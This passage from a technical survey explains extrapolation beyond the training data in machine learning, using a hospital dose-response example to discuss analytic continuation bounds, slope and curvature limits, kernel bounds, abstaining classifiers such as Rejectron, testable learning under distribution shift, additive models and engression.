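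*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) replaces the added distance with a multiplier. For a given set of candidate functions, the multiplier is the largest possible ratio between two candidates' maximum difference in the test region and their root-mean-square difference on the training distribution. If this ratio is finite and the candidates can approximate f well in both regions, a small training error implies a small test error. For polynomials of degree n in one input, the ratio is at most n times $g^n$, where g is the same growth factor as before.

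With one input, this forces a choice between accuracy and stability. Raising the degree makes the approximation error fall exponentially, but the ratio also rises exponentially. For 1/(1 + x²) at x = 1.2, letting the ratio grow tenfold allows the degree to rise by between three and four, which cuts the approximation error by a factor of only 2.6. If the ratio may grow only as a fixed power of the number of polynomial terms the data can support, the error also falls only as a power of that number, a rate Adcock and colleagues call algebraic.

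Their main results concern functions of very many inputs, even infinitely many, each uniform between −1 and 1 in training. The functions must be holomorphic and bounded by 1, and the required region is built from one ellipse per input. Each input i has a price $b_i$, and there is a total budget ε. The function must be holomorphic on every combination of ellipses that satisfies

$$\sum_i b_i\Big(\frac{\rho_i+\rho_i^{-1}}{2}-1\Big)\le\varepsilon.$$

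The bracket is how far ellipse i extends beyond 1 on the real axis. A low price allows a large ellipse, so f is very smooth in that input.

Test inputs may lie anywhere in a box where input i ranges from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$. The condition that links smoothness to the size of the box is

$$\sum_i b_i\big(g(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}-1\big)<\varepsilon,\qquad g(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1},$$

for some p between 0 and 1. In addition, the products $b_i\,g(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}$ must shrink fast enough for the sum of their p-th powers to be finite, even after each product is replaced by the largest one from that position onwards. Under these conditions, a least-squares fit to m examples has, with high probability, an error of at most about

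$$C\Big(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\Big)^{1-1/p}+\frac{\|e\|_2}{\log^2 m}$$

at every point of the box. Here $\|e\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared data errors. The guarantee covers any test distribution in the box, including one that puts every test input outside the training support. A smaller p gives a faster rate but permits a smaller box.

For example, suppose the prices add up to the budget ε and every input has the same range. The error is then guaranteed to fall roughly as 1/m (p = ½) only up to ω = 1.027, or 2.7% beyond the data. It is guaranteed to fall at some algebraic rate for any ω below 1.25. If the budget is ten times the sum of the prices, the 1/m rate is guaranteed up to about ω = 1.34.

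Adcock and colleagues use "blessing of high dimensionality" to mean that extrapolation worsens the convergence rate less, relative to ordinary prediction, when a function has many inputs. With infinitely many inputs, the error inside the training region already falls only algebraically, and extrapolation can keep the same exponent if the box has equal sides, whereas a function of one input loses its exponential rate. This does not make a problem with many inputs easier than a problem with one.

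The box may even widen without limit from one input to the next. If the weight of input i is a small enough multiple of 1/i³, its range may grow as √i, so that the hundredth input varies ten times as widely as in training. The error then falls almost as fast as $m^{-0.75}$, compared with almost $m^{-2}$ inside the training region. This seems less surprising given that, as Trefethen notes, a function that is analytic and bounded on the whole plane must be constant, and an analytic function bounded by 1 on a huge ellipse is nearly constant on the small part around the data. The later inputs can range widely because they hardly affect the answer.

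The noise term is a serious limitation for data like the hospital's. If each observation can be wrong by χ, then $\|e\|_2$ can be as large as χ√m, and the noise term eventually grows with more data. At the best sample size for p = ½, the final error is of order $\chi^{2/3}$, again a fractional power, as Trefethen's theorem requires. Adcock and colleagues designed the theory for small errors in scientific computing and leave large random noise to future work. The first term also shrinks slowly at first, since $m/\log^4 m$ stays below 1 until m reaches about 5,500. The estimator in the theorem depends on the size of the box, which must be known in advance, and is generally impractical to compute. The paper proves a similar result for neural networks, but with networks specially constructed to approximate the polynomials.

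### Experiments with ordinary methods

Adcock and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with standard methods that used no information about the test region. One experiment fitted polynomials to a function of 32 inputs for which the theory does not guarantee convergence once ω reaches 1.343. The error still fell algebraically at ω = 1.6 and ω = 1.8. The condition may be stricter than necessary, although a single well-behaved function is weak evidence about the worst case in its class.

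In another experiment, networks with 15 hidden layers of 150 units learned a standard ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. They trained on 10 to 1,280 examples, with 30 repetitions for each size. Nine of the inputs can extend to between 2.1 and 9 times their training range before the formula stops being holomorphic. The tenth has no limit, and the researchers set its maximum at 10. Each test box extended every input the same fraction θ of the way from its training range to its maximum. For every θ they tried, the error fell algebraically with the number of examples, at a rate that depended on θ.

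The Wasserstein distance in this experiment, in the root-mean-square version that goes with squared errors, works out at 9.1θ. Going a tenth of the way to the maximum already gives 0.91, whatever the number of examples. The measured squared errors were far below the distance and kept falling. (The comparison is loose, because the additive bound also multiplies the distance by a constant that depends on the slopes.)

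For two other engineering formulas, extrapolating accurately took more data than predicting inside the training region. For an electrical circuit with six inputs, the error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ inside the training region and as $m^{-0.19}$ in a box 1.3 times as wide. Halving the error therefore took about 6 times as many examples inside the training region and 38 times as many in the wider box. For a piston with seven inputs, the error fell as $m^{-0.44}$ inside the training region and as $m^{-0.21}$ in a box 1.4 times as wide.

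The last experiment used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A Fourier neural operator, a common type of network for such problems, learned to predict how a two-dimensional flow develops over 50 units of time from its initial state. It trained on 150 to 4,800 simulated flows. The initial states were random fields, which are rougher for lower values of a parameter α. Training used α = 2.5, and testing used lower values. The error fell algebraically with the number of training flows for every α tested, but more slowly as α approached 1. The squared errors were again well below the Wasserstein distance.

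This success is relevant to engineers who train on smooth simulations and then meet rough conditions, but the theory does not cover it because the theory requires bounded inputs. The random fields were Gaussian, so on the computational grid a rough field was possible in training, though extremely improbable. The experiment therefore tests prediction where training data are very sparse, while the tests on the wing, the circuit and the piston included inputs that could never have occurred in training.

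## Bounded function classes: ranges of answers, and abstaining

An analytic function has only one continuation, but small errors in the data can make that continuation useless. Limiting a function's size or steepness instead leaves many continuations, all within a range that the hospital can calculate, and small errors in the records shift the ends of that range only slightly.

### Limits on output, slope and curvature

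Suppose the hospital scores responses on a scale from 0 to 20, and F contains every continuous function with values on that scale. The records show that f(x) = 2x up to dose 1. Just above dose 1, a continuous function can rise or fall as steeply as we like, so the mean response to a dose of 1.001 or 1,000 could be anything from 0 to 20. Predicting 10 keeps the excess squared error to at most 100, whereas in Proposition 4.7 the excess has no limit. But the hospital could have given the same guarantee before it treated anyone, and more records of doses up to 1 would not narrow the range.

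With a limit on the slope, the range of possible answers widens with distance from the data. If the mean response is 2 at dose 1 and never changes by more than 3 per unit of dose, it must lie between −1 and 5 at dose 2, and between −10 and 14 at dose 5.

A limit on the curvature also makes use of the slope at the edge of the data, which is 2. If the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of dose, then

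$$2x-\tfrac12(x-1)^2\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ 2x+\tfrac12(x-1)^2\qquad\text{for } x>1.$$

| Dose | Output from 0 to 20 | Slope at most 3 | Curvature at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 to 20 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 2.195 to 2.205 |
| 2 | 0 to 20 | −1 to 5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 20 | −10 to 14 | 2 to 18 |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | −25 to 29 | −20.5 to 60.5 |

The curvature limit gives a much narrower range than the slope limit near the data, but its range widens with the square of the distance. From dose 7 upwards, the slope limit is more informative. Someone who trusts both limits can get a slightly narrower range than the overlap of the two. At dose 5 the ranges overlap from 2 to 14, but a function can reach 14 only if its slope jumps to 3 immediately after dose 1, which would break the curvature limit. The highest value compatible with both limits is 13.5.

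The middle of the range is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. At any dose x above 1, the middle is 2 under the slope limit and 2x under the curvature limit. So a random forest's constant tails minimize the worst-case error if we assume only the slope limit, and NILE's straight tails minimize it if we assume only the curvature limit.

Ranges are narrower in a gap than beyond the last data point, because data on both sides constrain the function. Suppose the hospital also had records for doses between 2 and 3, with a mean response of 4 at dose 2. At dose 1.5, the slope limit allows 0.5 to 3.5 given the data on the left and 2.5 to 5.5 given the data on the right, so only 2.5 to 3.5 satisfies both.

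### From a slope limit to a bound on the excess error

Christiansen and colleagues use a slope limit to bound the worst-case risk. Let K be the limit, and let δ be the largest distance from any new dose to the nearest point of the support. Take two functions $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ in F that agree on the support, a new dose x, and the support point z nearest to it. Since $\tilde f(z)=f^*(z)$,

$$|\tilde f(x)-f^*(x)|\ \le\ |\tilde f(x)-\tilde f(z)|+|f^*(z)-f^*(x)|\ \le\ 2K|x-z|\ \le\ 2\delta K.$$

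Now let $\tilde f$ be the true causal function and let the hospital predict with $f^*$. If every intervention removes the confounding, the noise is unrelated to the new doses, and the excess error is the mean squared difference between the two functions. It is therefore at most 4δ²K², the simplest case of Proposition 4.5. As in Proposition 4.4, the training distribution must identify f on the support. If everyone gets a dose of 2, then δ = 1, and with K = 3 the bound is 36. The excess error is close to 36 if the hospital predicts nearly 5 and the true mean is nearly −1.

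The bound is this large because it holds for every function in F that fits the records, including those at the ends of the range. Predicting the middle of the range cuts the bound to δ²K², which is 9 in the example, because the middle is never more than δK from the truth. No other prediction has a smaller bound, because every number is at least 3 away from one end of the range.

Both bounds use the distance of the furthest new dose, however rare that dose is. If only one patient in a hundred gets a dose of 2 and the rest stay in the old range, the same argument limits the excess to 0.36, although the proposition's formula still gives 36.

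Confounding can loosen the bound further if the set contains some interventions that remove the confounding and others that do not. Under those that do not, the noise in Y may be related to the dose, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then adds 4δKσ to the bound, where σ² is the variance of that noise. In the hospital σ is about 0.29, so the extra term is about 3.5 when δ = 1. The extra term matters more, relative to the squared term, when the new doses are close to the old ones. At δ = 0.01 the squared term is 0.0036 and the extra term is 0.035. For small δ, the guaranteed excess therefore shrinks only in proportion to the distance, rather than to its square.

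If all the interventions preserve the confounding, the causal function is generally not the best predictor. The hospital can instead take one model that fits its records and find a function whose worst-case risk in that model is within ε of the lowest possible. By Proposition 4.6, the excess of this function under any other model that fits the records is at most

$$\varepsilon+12\delta^2K^2+32\delta K\sigma+4\sqrt2\,\delta K\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

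With ε = 0 and the numbers above, the bound is about 136. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz several times, so the constants are probably much too large, but the bound falls to ε as the new doses approach the support.

### Limits on a kernel norm

Kernel methods, such as support vector machines and Gaussian-process regression, limit the norm of the function. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. It defines a space of functions in which the value h(x) of any function h equals the inner product of h with k(x, ·).

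Suppose f has a norm of at most B, and let s be the function with the smallest norm that matches f at the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Their difference h is zero at those inputs, so its inner product with each $k(x_i,\cdot)$ is zero. Subtracting any weighted sum of these functions from k(x, ·) therefore leaves the inner product with h unchanged, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$|f(x)-s(x)|\ \le\ \|h\|\,P(x)\ \le\ B\,P(x),\qquad P(x)=\min_{c}\Big\|k(x,\cdot)-\sum_i c_i\,k(x_i,\cdot)\Big\|.$$

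Since s and h are orthogonal, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖h‖², so the norm of h is at most B. The factor P(x) is zero at the training inputs and grows away from them. It depends only on the inputs, so the hospital could calculate it before seeing any responses.

For example, with the kernel min(x, x′), the squared norm of a function that is zero at dose 0 is its total squared slope, $\int f'(x)^2dx$. If the hospital knows f on the whole of $[0,1]$, then P(x) is √(x − 1) for doses above 1. Suppose B² = 13. The known part, 2x, uses 4 of this, which leaves 9 for all higher doses, so f(x) must lie within 3√(x − 1) of f(1) = 2. At dose 2 the range is −1 to 5, the same as under the slope limit, but at dose 5 it is 2 ± 6 instead of 2 ± 12. A function whose total squared slope is limited cannot stay steep forever, so even the straight line 2x is outside the range above dose 3.25.

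With the popular Gaussian kernel, P(x) rises towards 1 far from the training inputs. The range then stops widening, and the limit on the norm acts like a limit on the output. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are analytic, so knowing the exact values over a whole interval would make P(x) zero everywhere. The range has width only because real data sets are finite, and the instability of analytic continuation applies here too.

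### Derivatives no more extreme than those observed

Nobody can confirm from the dose records that a slope limit of 3 holds outside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann take the limit from the data. They choose an order q, such as 1 for slope or 2 for curvature, and explicitly assume that in every direction the q-th derivative is no more extreme outside the support than inside it.

Suppose q = 1, and let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes on the support. For a dose x above the support, every old dose z then gives a lower and an upper limit, and the tightest of these are

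$$\sup_{z}\,\big[f(z)+m(x-z)\big]\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ \inf_{z}\,\big[f(z)+M(x-z)\big].$$

For higher orders, a Taylor polynomial around z replaces f(z). Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, on any closed, bounded region, functions satisfying the derivative limits come arbitrarily close to both bounds, so tightening the bounds requires another assumption. They also prove that the midpoint between the bounds has the smallest worst-case squared error at every input.

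In the original hospital the slope is 2 at every old dose, so the two bounds coincide and the prediction for a dose of 2 is exactly 4. The bounds can also coincide in a gap between observed doses. If the steepest observed slope is 2 and the response rises from 2 at dose 1 to 4 at dose 2, with no doses observed in between, the response must follow a straight line across the gap.

Different choices of q can give contradictory predictions, even though each assumes "nothing more extreme than before". In the earlier comparison of continuations, one response was 2x − x²/2. Its slope falls from 2 to 1 between doses 0 and 1, so with q = 1 the response at dose 2 lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Its curvature is −1 throughout, so with q = 2 the response at dose 2 is exactly 2, which is outside that range.

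The first-order version is also a poor fit for many drugs. If the response is x/(x + 0.5), the slope keeps falling as the dose rises, and the smallest slope up to dose 1 is 0.22. The lower bound at dose 10 is then 2.67, but the true response is 0.95. The assumption is more plausible if the old doses include some at which the response has already levelled off.

Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the bounds with a procedure called Xtrapolation, which works with any regression method. It estimates slopes at the training inputs by fitting low-degree polynomials to the method's predictions at neighbouring points, using a random forest to determine which points are neighbours. It then applies the formula to every training point with the smallest and largest slopes, and keeps the tightest limits. If the estimated lower bound exceeds the upper one, the procedure replaces both with their average. The estimated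 bounds are consistent if the fitted function and its derivatives converge to the true ones everywhere on the support and the sample fills the support. Pfister and Bühlmann support their slope estimates with simulations and informal arguments, but do not prove that the estimates meet the convergence condition.

To use these bounds, the user does not need to know where the support of the training data ends. With enough data, the two bounds agree inside the support and separate outside it only as far as the assumption leaves the function undetermined. The gap between them, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, measures how much a prediction depends on extrapolation. In simulations with half of the test points inside the support, Pfister and Bühlmann ranked the points by this score and could accept about 75% of them before the error rose sharply. Ranking by distance to the nearest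 training point allowed them to accept only 50%, because some distant points were still easy to predict. However, the simulated functions were designed to satisfy the assumption.

The tests on real data are more informative. One task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the other was to predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from their sex, size and weight. Pfister and Bühlmann sorted each data set by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven. They compared four standard ways of constructing intervals meant to contain 80% of the responses. Two used conformal calibration, which guarantees 80% coverage when training and test data come from the same distribution.

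All four methods did well when the eight parts were random. When the parts were ranges of crown area or shell length, the standard intervals sometimes covered far too few responses. The intervals adjusted with Xtrapolation avoided this and were, if anything, somewhat too wide. This is encouraging evidence for the assumption, but six of the eight parts had training data on both sides, where slope limits are most effective. Only the two parts with the smallest and largest trees or shells tested prediction beyond the range of the training data.

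### Anchor functions

A limit can also be a rough approximation of f with a known maximum error. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, call such an approximation an anchor function. They measure the distance between two functions by the square root of their integrated squared difference over the new region. If the anchor has maximum error r, then f lies in a ball of radius r around it, and any function in that ball is within 2r of f. With several anchors, f lies in the overlap of their balls, and any function in the overlap is within twice the smallest radius of f.

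Their method takes any prediction g and, if it lies outside the ball, replaces it with the nearest function inside. The ball is convex and contains f, so this step always brings the prediction closer to f. If g was a distance Δ from the ball, its error falls by an amount between

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{r+\Delta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta.$$

In one test, Hay and Sharon fitted a polynomial of degree 12 to noisy data from a damped oscillation between times −1 and 0, then used it to predict the oscillation from 0 to 1. The anchor was the constant zero, with r = 1.2, which required knowing only that the oscillation would stay within 1.2 of zero. The correction reduced the error from 1.74 to 1.15, but predicting zero would have given an error of only about 0.47. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the original prediction, which may be very poor, but not on the anchor.

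Without an anchor from outside knowledge, a fitted model can serve as one, provided that f is a combination of finitely many known functions. The radius is then √κ times the model's error on the old region, where κ is the largest possible ratio of the squared error in the new region to the squared error in the old one. κ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that can be computed in advance. The multiplier √κ is close to the one Adcock and colleagues use for polynomials, and it can be very large. In a test with 20 polynomial terms, κ was about 372,000, even though the new region was only a twentieth of the whole interval.

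Hay and Sharon also applied the method to a profile of the Earth's magnetic field, fitting polynomials of degree 8 and predicting the field near the pole. Here κ was 309, so errors could grow by a factor of up to 17.6. They used the least-squares fit as the anchor to correct a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. This reduced the ridge regression's error by 79%, even though the guarantee did not strictly apply, since the real field is not exactly a polynomial of degree 8.

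When the worst-case radius is too large to be useful, they derive smaller radii that hold with a chosen probability. This requires treating the direction of the fitted model's error as uniformly random. I see no general reason to expect that, since a model that omits a trend errs in a particular direction.

### Why low complexity does not close a gap

All the limits so far restrict how much a function can change. Learning theorists more often restrict how complicated the class is. For yes-or-no classifiers, the usual measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

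Threshold rules, which predict a good response only above some dose, can label any single dose either way, but no threshold labels the lower of two doses good and the higher one poor. The VC dimension is therefore 1, so the class is easy to learn if the new doses come from the same distribution as the training doses. With n noiseless examples, the error for a class of VC dimension d is of order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

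Now suppose the old doses fill $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, and all patients in the lower range responded poorly while all patients in the upper range responded well. Every threshold between 1 and 2 fits the records. If a new policy gives everyone a dose of 1.5, the right prediction depends on whether the true threshold is above or below 1.5, and a hospital that guesses wrong will be wrong about every patient.

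The same class does settle the label for a dose of 100, because every threshold that fits the records classifies that dose as good. Low complexity leaves some inputs outside the support undecided and settles others, and the VC dimension does not determine which. A slope limit could at least give a narrow range of values at 1.5, but when there are only two possible answers, the class either settles on one or leaves both possible.

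### Abstaining on undecided inputs

A classifier can abstain on inputs where the functions in the class that fit the training data disagree. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees for abstaining classifiers that cover every class of bounded VC dimension and arbitrary training and test distributions. The learner sees the unlabelled test inputs in advance, as in domain adaptation. The true classifier must belong to the class and be the same for the training and test data.

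The learner needs the unlabelled inputs. Suppose a drug works only within some interval of doses, and no patient in the sample has responded. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring doses, so a learner that abstained in every gap would answer almost nowhere. A learner that has the list of new doses can abstain only in the gaps that contain many of them and predict no response elsewhere. It can then make only a few errors, because few of the new doses fall in the other gaps.

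The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, does this for any class. It first finds a classifier h that fits the training data. Then it searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting inputs already rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

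This works because the true classifier is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If it disagreed with h on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the search could have continued. So when the search stops, h's errors on the inputs it still answers make up at most a fraction ε of the test batch. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which implies that it seldom rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

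Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − p, the rejection rate on the training distribution is at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/p)}{n},$$

and the share of wrong answers on the test distribution is at most 2ε*. Here n is the number of labelled training examples, and the learner needs as many unlabelled test inputs. For threshold rules, a million of each and p = 0.01, the rejection rate is at most 1.1% and the error rate at most 2.2%. The dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, so halving the total of errors and rejections can take four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

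The rejection guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution. The rejection rate on new inputs can exceed the rate on old ones by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If the supports do not overlap, this distance is 1 and the bound allows any rejection rate. Rejectron may then reject every new input, as it should if all the new doses are 1.5. It would reject none if all the new doses were above 3, although those are also outside the training support.

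Noise weakens the result considerably. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a fraction η of both training and test examples, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, so 1% noise can lead to a combined rate of around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where rejections would fall mostly on one group of people. Their example is a system that classifies gender from photographs and was trained on few dark-skinned faces. In such cases they recommend collecting more varied data, or not using machine learning at all.

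### Testing for a shift before predicting

The learner can also accept or reject the test set as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), it inspects the unlabelled test inputs and returns a classifier only if it accepts them. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution must be at most ε, with high probability. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept with high probability. The second condition prevents it from always rejecting, but still allows it to reject a harmless shift.

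This approach is meant to save computing time. Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best classifier in the class for any labelled data set, and for many classes nobody knows a fast one. Comparing the two distributions in full would be no easier, since the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

Klivans and colleagues compare only *moments*, which are the averages of products of up to k inputs. If the test moments are close to those of the training distribution, the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are therefore also close on the test distribution. The method works for classes whose members fit tightly between two low-degree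 polynomials, such as small decision trees and intersections of a few *halfspaces*, which are classifiers with a flat boundary.

There is a faster method for a single halfspace. If the training data contain both labels, they determine the boundary so precisely that the algorithm only has to check that few test inputs lie close to it. If nearly all the training labels are the same, the algorithm uses moments to check that nearly all the test labels will be that label too. With D input variables, the running time is D raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), whereas using moments alone would raise the power to about 1/ε².

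For some classes, learning with a test for shift takes much longer than ordinary learning. One example is the class of yes-or-no functions of D binary inputs that never switch from yes to no when an input changes from 0 to 1. Ordinary learning of this class takes time exponential in roughly √D, while learning with a test for shift takes time exponential in D.

Most of these algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution or are uniform over all strings of D binary values. Every possible test input is then inside the support, so the test protects only against test inputs concentrating in regions where training inputs are sparse. The algorithm for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin also covers bounded distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. In that case, the training data determine the direction of the boundary, and because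 the boundary is flat, it can continue beyond the ball in only one way.

Later work has extended both approaches. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) improves the algorithms for intersections of halfspaces and proves lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) covers the case where inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert correctly labeled inputs of its choice among random ones. For any class of finite VC dimension, a learner that knows the distribution of the random inputs can keep its mistakes to a vanishing share of all inputs while rarely abstaining. This guarantee doesn't count abstentions on the adversary's inputs, just as Rejectron's guarantee on rejections doesn't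 cover the new distribution. If those abstentions counted, an adversary could raise their number by repeatedly sending doses of 1.5.

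## Assumptions about how inputs combine and where noise enters

Rejectron abstains where its function class does not determine the answer. A hospital that needs a prediction for an untried treatment can instead make an assumption about structure, such as how the effects of two drugs combine or how differences between patients arise, and leave the individual response curves almost unrestricted.

### Adding separate effects

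Suppose the hospital has given each of two drugs alone but never both together, with these mean responses.

| | Without second drug | With second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Without first drug | 1 | 4 |
| With first drug | 3 | ? |

If the effects are additive, meaning that $f(x_1,x_2)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, the first drug adds 2 to the response whether or not the patient takes the second. The missing value is therefore 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The same calculation works for doses:

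$$f(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,0)+f(0,x_2)-f(0,0).$$

The records for each drug alone supply every term on the right. The two curves can have any shape, so the hospital does not need to assume a slope limit or smoothness. But additivity only helps with new combinations of doses that the hospital has already tried separately. The hospital still cannot predict the effect of a dose of 1.5 of either drug, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ can take any values at doses above 1.

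This method fails if the drugs interact. The function $1+2x_1+3x_2+c\,x_1x_2$ matches all three recorded means for every c, because the product $x_1x_2$ is zero unless the patient takes both drugs. The response to both drugs is 6 + c, which could take any value. The hospital could test additivity by trying a few combinations, but only for those combinations. Finding additive effects at doses up to ½ would not rule out an interaction that begins at higher doses.

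Even if the effects are additive, observing each drug over its whole range may not be enough to predict the response to new combinations. Suppose every patient got either low doses of both drugs or high doses of both. Raising $f_1$ and lowering $f_2$ by c at high doses leaves the fit to every recorded response unchanged. But it adds c to the prediction for a high dose of the first drug with a low dose of the second.

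*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives conditions that exclude such cases. Each input's marginal distribution must not shift much between training and test, although the joint distribution may. The covariance of the inputs must also be well conditioned, which excludes inputs that almost always move together. Under these conditions, an additive model with a small training error also has a small test error.

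If an additive model fitted to the table has errors $e_{00}$, $e_{10}$ and $e_{01}$ in the three recorded cells, its error in the missing cell is $e_{10}+e_{01}-e_{00}$. If each recorded cell holds a third of the patients, the squared error in the missing cell is at most nine times the mean squared error on the records. If only 1% of the patients took the second drug and the rest were split evenly, the factor would be about 104. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, point out that Dong and Ma's guarantee applies to the average error over the test distribution, not the error at a particular input.

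### What the spread of responses reveals

Regression models usually add the noise last, as in $Y=f(X)+\xi_Y$. The responses at dose 1 then vary around f(1), and their spread carries no information about f at any other dose. Shen and Meinshausen studied what changes if the noise enters before the curve:

$$Y=g(X+\eta).$$

They call this a pre-additive noise model. In the hospital, X could be the dose a patient swallows and X + η the amount the body absorbs. Suppose doctors assign doses between 0 and 1 at random, η is uniform between −½ and ½, and g is increasing. Some patients on dose 1 absorb as much as 1.5, so the strongest responses at dose 1 show how g behaves up to 1.5.

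The hospital knows neither g nor the distribution of η, but it can work out both. Since η has a median of zero, the median response at dose x is g(x), which gives g from 0 to 1. Patients on a dose of ½ absorb between 0 and 1, where the hospital now knows g. Applying the inverse of g to their responses gives the amounts they absorbed, and so the distribution of η. And because g is increasing, the α-quantile of the response at dose x is

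$$Q_\alpha(Y\mid X=x)=g\big(x+Q_\alpha(\eta)\big).$$

The 90th percentile of η is 0.4, so the 90th percentile of the responses at dose 1 is g(1.4). Higher percentiles give the values of g at inputs up to 1.5.

For example, suppose one candidate for g has a slope of 2 throughout, and another has a slope of 2 up to 1 and a slope of ½ above 1. Both give the same median responses to doses up to 1. But the 90th percentile at dose 1 is 2.8 under the first candidate and 2.2 under the second, so we can tell them apart with enough records.

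Shen and Meinshausen assume that the noise is symmetric and independent of X, and that g is nonlinear, twice differentiable and either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. They prove (Theorem 2) that the distribution of responses then determines g up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$, the sum of the largest training input and the largest possible noise, so a larger maximum noise allows prediction further from the data. Fitting only the mean or a single quantile does not give this result, because a flexible increasing function that fits the training data can continue in any increasing way beyond it.

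How far the hospital can predict also depends on which statistic of the response it needs. The model determines the median up to dose 1.5 and the 10th percentile up to dose 1.9. It determines the 90th percentile only up to dose 1.1, because the patients at that percentile absorb 0.4 more than they swallow. The mean depends on all the patients, so it is not determined exactly at any dose above 1. If the slope of g is known to lie between 0 and 3, two functions that fit the old mean responses can differ by 1.5 at dose 1.5. If their models also match the whole distribution of responses, the means can differ by at most 0.375 at that dose.

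If the noise is unbounded, the records in principle determine g everywhere (Theorem 1), but a finite sample does not. With normal noise of standard deviation ¼, only about 1 in 740 patients on dose 1 absorbs more than 1.75.

The method also requires the response to keep rising. If g peaks at 1.2 and then falls, a patient who absorbs 1.4 may have the same response as one who absorbs 1, so the percentiles no longer show how much each patient absorbed. Shen and Meinshausen only require g to be increasing within $\eta_{\max}$ of the edge of the data, but part of that range lies outside the support.

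The hospital can partly test the model by checking whether responses vary more where the curve is steeper. But it cannot confirm that the noise acts like extra dose. The strong responders at dose 1 may be more sensitive to the drug, even if they absorbed no more of it than anyone else. Differences in sensitivity could produce the same distribution of responses at every old dose, whatever happens at higher doses.

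### Engression in practice

Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen built on this idea, trains a neural network to simulate responses. The network takes a dose and a random number ε and outputs one simulated response. For each patient, the algorithm draws several random numbers and simulates a response from each. It then adjusts the network by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

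where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term penalizes distance from the real response, and the second rewards variety among the simulated ones. Suppose half the responses at some dose are 0 and half are 2. A network that always outputs 1 has a loss of 1, while one that outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability has a loss of 1 − ½ = ½. In general, the expected loss is lowest only when the simulated distribution equals the real one. To predict at a new dose, the user simulates many responses there and takes their mean or a quantile.

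Shen and Meinshausen first tested engression on four simulated curves, with normal noise added to the input before the curve was applied. The training inputs went no higher than 2, and the noise rarely exceeded 2. Over 20 repetitions, the estimated medians stayed close to the truth up to inputs of about 4 and then began to diverge. Networks of the same design that learned only the mean or the median gave widely scattered predictions outside the training range.

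They then used real data from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They made 59 prediction tasks from 30 pairs of variables and split each one ten different ways, always with the test inputs outside the range of the training inputs. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the lowest that any method achieved on the same split. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation within the training range.

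| Method | Over 10% above the lowest error | Over twice the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Network fitted to the median | 44% | 9% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Network fitted to the mean | 56% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

In nearly every pair, each variable served once as the input and once as the response. The pre-additive model cannot hold in both directions unless the relation is linear, so engression's assumption was false in many of the tasks, but it still did well. Linear regression often came second, which suggests that many of the real relations were close to linear outside the training range.

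Shen and Meinshausen worked out what engression does when the noise is added after the curve is applied, but only for a quadratic curve and two training doses. The responses then vary equally at both doses. In a pre-additive model, a curved g would make them vary more at the dose where it is steeper, so engression fits a straight line through the two mean responses. If the true curve is $x+x^2$ and the doses are 1 and 2, that line is $4x-2$. At dose 4 it gives 14 instead of 20, and more patients at the same two doses would not correct this error.

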